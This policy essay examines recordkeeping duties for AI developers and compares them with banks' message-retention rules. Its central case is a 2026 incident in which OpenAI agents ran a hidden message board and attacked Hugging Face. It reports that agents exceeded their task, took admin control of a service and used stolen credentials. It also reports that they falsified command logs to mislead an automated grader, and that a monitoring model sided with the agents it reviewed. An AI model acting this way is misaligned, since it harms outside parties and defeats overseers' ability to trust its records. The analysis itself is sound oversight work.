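On 26 January 2024, the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission responded to the spread of such tools. They changed the standard wording of their letters telling companies to preserve documents, and of their demands for information, according to Covington's *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies’ Preservation Obligations* (2024). JD Supra's *FTC and DOJ Update Preservation Obligation Guidance* adds that the new wording also applies to grand jury subpoenas and expressly covers "Messaging Applications" and "Collaborative Work Environments". The agencies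 said they were not creating a new duty, because companies have always had to keep relevant messages during an investigation or lawsuit.

That duty starts much later than a broker-dealer's. Under Rule 17a-4, a firm must keep a customer's text from the day it arrives, whether or not anyone is investigating. An AI developer that faces no investigation and has no reason to expect a lawsuit can generally let its chats expire every night. If someone used the model released in June 2028 in an attack a year later, the preservation letter would arrive long after the researcher's warning had been deleted.

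### What is known about AI developers' own messages

The most detailed evidence comes from one AI developer's accusation against another. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and his social network X sued Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's products. In a motion of 2 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of deliberately destroying evidence and attached a sworn declaration from xAI's former chief financial officer.

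He had worked there from April to July 2025, and described disappearing messages as "the default way to communicate within the company". He said that Musk set their messages to delete within a week, and that executives made more sensitive information disappear sooner. He couldn't remember anyone telling him to preserve documents, even though xAI was already suing OpenAI in another case.

The former finance chief now works for OpenAI, so his account deserves some caution. When OpenAI asked xAI to admit using such messages, xAI denied it, saying it was not currently aware of any. That denial carries little weight because xAI could not find messages that had been automatically deleted. No ruling on the motion seems to be public. The subjects the former finance chief listed were strategy, finance, operations and how xAI's chatbot compared with its rivals, not safety. But if his account is right,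 a safety warning would probably have been sent through the same default channel.

OpenAI's motion also cites earlier criticism from judges, including a Delaware court's 2022 conclusion that people on Musk's side of the dispute over his purchase of Twitter had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves. OpenAI wanted the court in the antitrust case to ban disappearing messages at xAI and appoint a neutral forensic inspector, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*.

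OpenAI faces a similar accusation itself. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) reports that Apple told a court in a separate trade secrets dispute that OpenAI was actively destroying evidence. Both accusations come from opponents with something to gain, and neither is proven.

There is even less evidence about unminuted meetings and tests that nobody wrote up. This is only weak evidence that they are rare, because they leave so little for an opponent to find.

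### The agents' message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant to isolate the AI agents from one another, but they shared an internal service for downloading software, and some began leaving messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that from 8 to 13 July roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

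OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. These are the main dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs start leaving notes for one another in the shared service |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an improvised board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
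| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has gained administrator-level control of the service; they take it offline and preserve its storage |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
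| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare records and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

A banker's missing text might exist only on two private phones, but these messages were on OpenAI's own servers. Some of its staff had seen a board eight weeks before the company made the connection. The main failure was therefore that the people who saw the signs didn't understand them or didn't tell anyone who would. OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

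The 27 June advice is also the closest thing in the public record to an ordinary safety decision that might have left little trace. A few people on call looked at an alert and decided that a test could continue. An investigator would want to know what they saw and why it didn't worry them. OpenAI may well have kept a note, but the three US state laws don't require one, and the public probably knows about the decision only because of what happened next.

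Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. The company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate its key findings. METR did not check OpenAI's report or see it before publication.

### How investigators rebuilt the exchange

OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR combined this copy with transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and finished but not when it took each action, so METR estimated those times. It checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time.

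OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that this left its evidence incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board, including some from the first set. To estimate how much was still missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Regulators could not run this check on the banks, because nobody had a complete list of the texts to compare with the ones the banks handed over.

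Some of the transcripts were partly false. In about 7% of them, agents had tested ways to make the log show a different command from the one that ran. All the examples METR found were small and easy to spot. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to read the transcripts, and they looked for ways to hide how they got their answers.

The board may also have been altered. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed or deleted much, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI could have checked if it had sent a copy of each message to write-once storage outside the agents' reach. Those copies would still have included the falsified commands, because those entries were wrong from the start.

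### How far the comparison with bankers goes

The bankers knew their firms banned texting about business and did it anyway. The law also required the firms to keep messages relating to their business "as such".

An AI researcher can choose a disappearing chat just as a banker can, and may know that company policy forbids it. But xAI's former finance chief says that an investor close to Musk told him to use one as soon as he was hired. The larger difference from banking is that no US law defines which safety messages an AI developer must keep, so a researcher who sends a warning by Signal usually doesn't cause her employer to break a recordkeeping rule. Legislators would first have to define which messages count, and they could expect some of the same arguments that the SEC has had over the phrase "business as such". A message calling a model's filter flimsy is plainly about safety, but one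 asking a colleague to talk before Thursday's meeting may or may not be.

Some of the agents partly resembled bankers who knew the rule and broke it. METR found written reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. There is less evidence that they chose the board to avoid being recorded. One of the earliest notes asked whether another agent had a missing file, and the agents posted it with a shared login that OpenAI had issued. Convenience may explain their use of the board, as it probably explains most bankers' texting.

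Under a rule like 17a-4, regulators wouldn't need to establish what the agents knew or intended, because the duty to keep records falls on the firm. The rule could also cover everything an agent writes, since agents have no private conversations to protect, although their logs may contain other people's data. A list of approved channels would be of little use, because the agents turned a service for downloading software into a message board, and METR found that some of them also shared files through outside websites. Recording each agent's output at the source is more reliable, because it works wherever the agent sends the output. The transcripts did this fairly well in July, which is why METR could trace so many messages to the agents that wrote them.

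### Sampling phones and transcripts

The SEC's method of sampling employees' phones would work less well on disappearing messages. If a researcher's chats delete themselves after a week, an inspector who searches her phone in June won't find the messages from March. The inspector might still find that she has chats with colleagues that are set to delete, and could check those settings without reading any messages.

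Reading the messages would be a serious intrusion, because a personal phone also holds family conversations, medical details and perhaps talks with another employer. Developers could reduce the need for it by issuing work phones that archive texts, as Qatalyst did. It would be harder to keep researchers candid. A researcher who expects strangers to read her tentative doubts may voice them only in person, leaving the developer with even less of a record than before.

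Sampling suits agents better. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in these tests. Suppose the number was 30,000, so that the 1,200 on the board made up 4%. The chance that a random sample of *n* transcripts would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.96ⁿ

This is about 71% for 30 transcripts and about 98% for 100. METR's $400,000 analysis cost about $300 per transcript, so a sample of 100 might cost $30,000. That is cheap for a frontier developer, but the sample only helps if the reader recognises what is in it.

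The readers would mostly have to be AI systems, because many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie. A developer would do better to use a different model for this work and have people check some of its conclusions.

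### Records held by other companies

Hugging Face had its own record of the attack. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events before it knew whose model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation.

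The CFTC caught Morgan Stanley in a similar way, through messages that someone else had kept. But Hugging Face's records were not enough by themselves. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and neither company made the connection until OpenAI had investigated an internal alert. The method also works only if the activity leaves the developer's systems. If the agents had written only to one another, no other company would have had records to compare.

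If a cloud provider's usage logs show a large run with no matching report, the run could be a test that nobody wrote up. But many runs have nothing to do with safety, so an inspector would need the developer to explain each one. The provider would also probably refuse to disclose its customer's business without a contract or legal order.

Outside evaluators can see much more, but only on the developer's terms. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its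 conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested legislation to force developers to accept independent investigators after serious incidents. Such investigations would be intrusive and slow. METR estimates that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

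### Self-reporting and whistleblowing

OpenAI announced its role in the attack the day after finding the connection. By then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had published its own disclosure and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that someone would trace the attack. It described the message boards of May in its August report, after the attack had drawn attention to them. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the banks' experience that firms come forward when they expect to be caught. A regulator that gave credit for self-reporting would also reduce the penalty that makes firms careful.

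When a meeting has no minutes, or someone has deleted a test's results, the only evidence may be the memory of a person who was there. The nearest public example is the declaration about xAI, in which a former executive described how colleagues used messages that no longer exist. His account is valuable, but weaker because he gave it for a competitor that had since hired him. An employee without another job to go to risks her career by speaking, and the state laws might not protect her. Managers who fear a leak may also stop inviting doubters to meetings, which would make their decisions worse and harder to trace.

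Agents might be able to report one another. METR quotes the reasoning of an agent that refused to take part in the attack and called another agent's activity malicious. If OpenAI had given its agents a simple way to alert staff, and this agent had used it, a single report might have exposed the board. Staff would still have to tell genuine reports from false alarms, though, and on 27 June they had a genuine alert and let the test continue.
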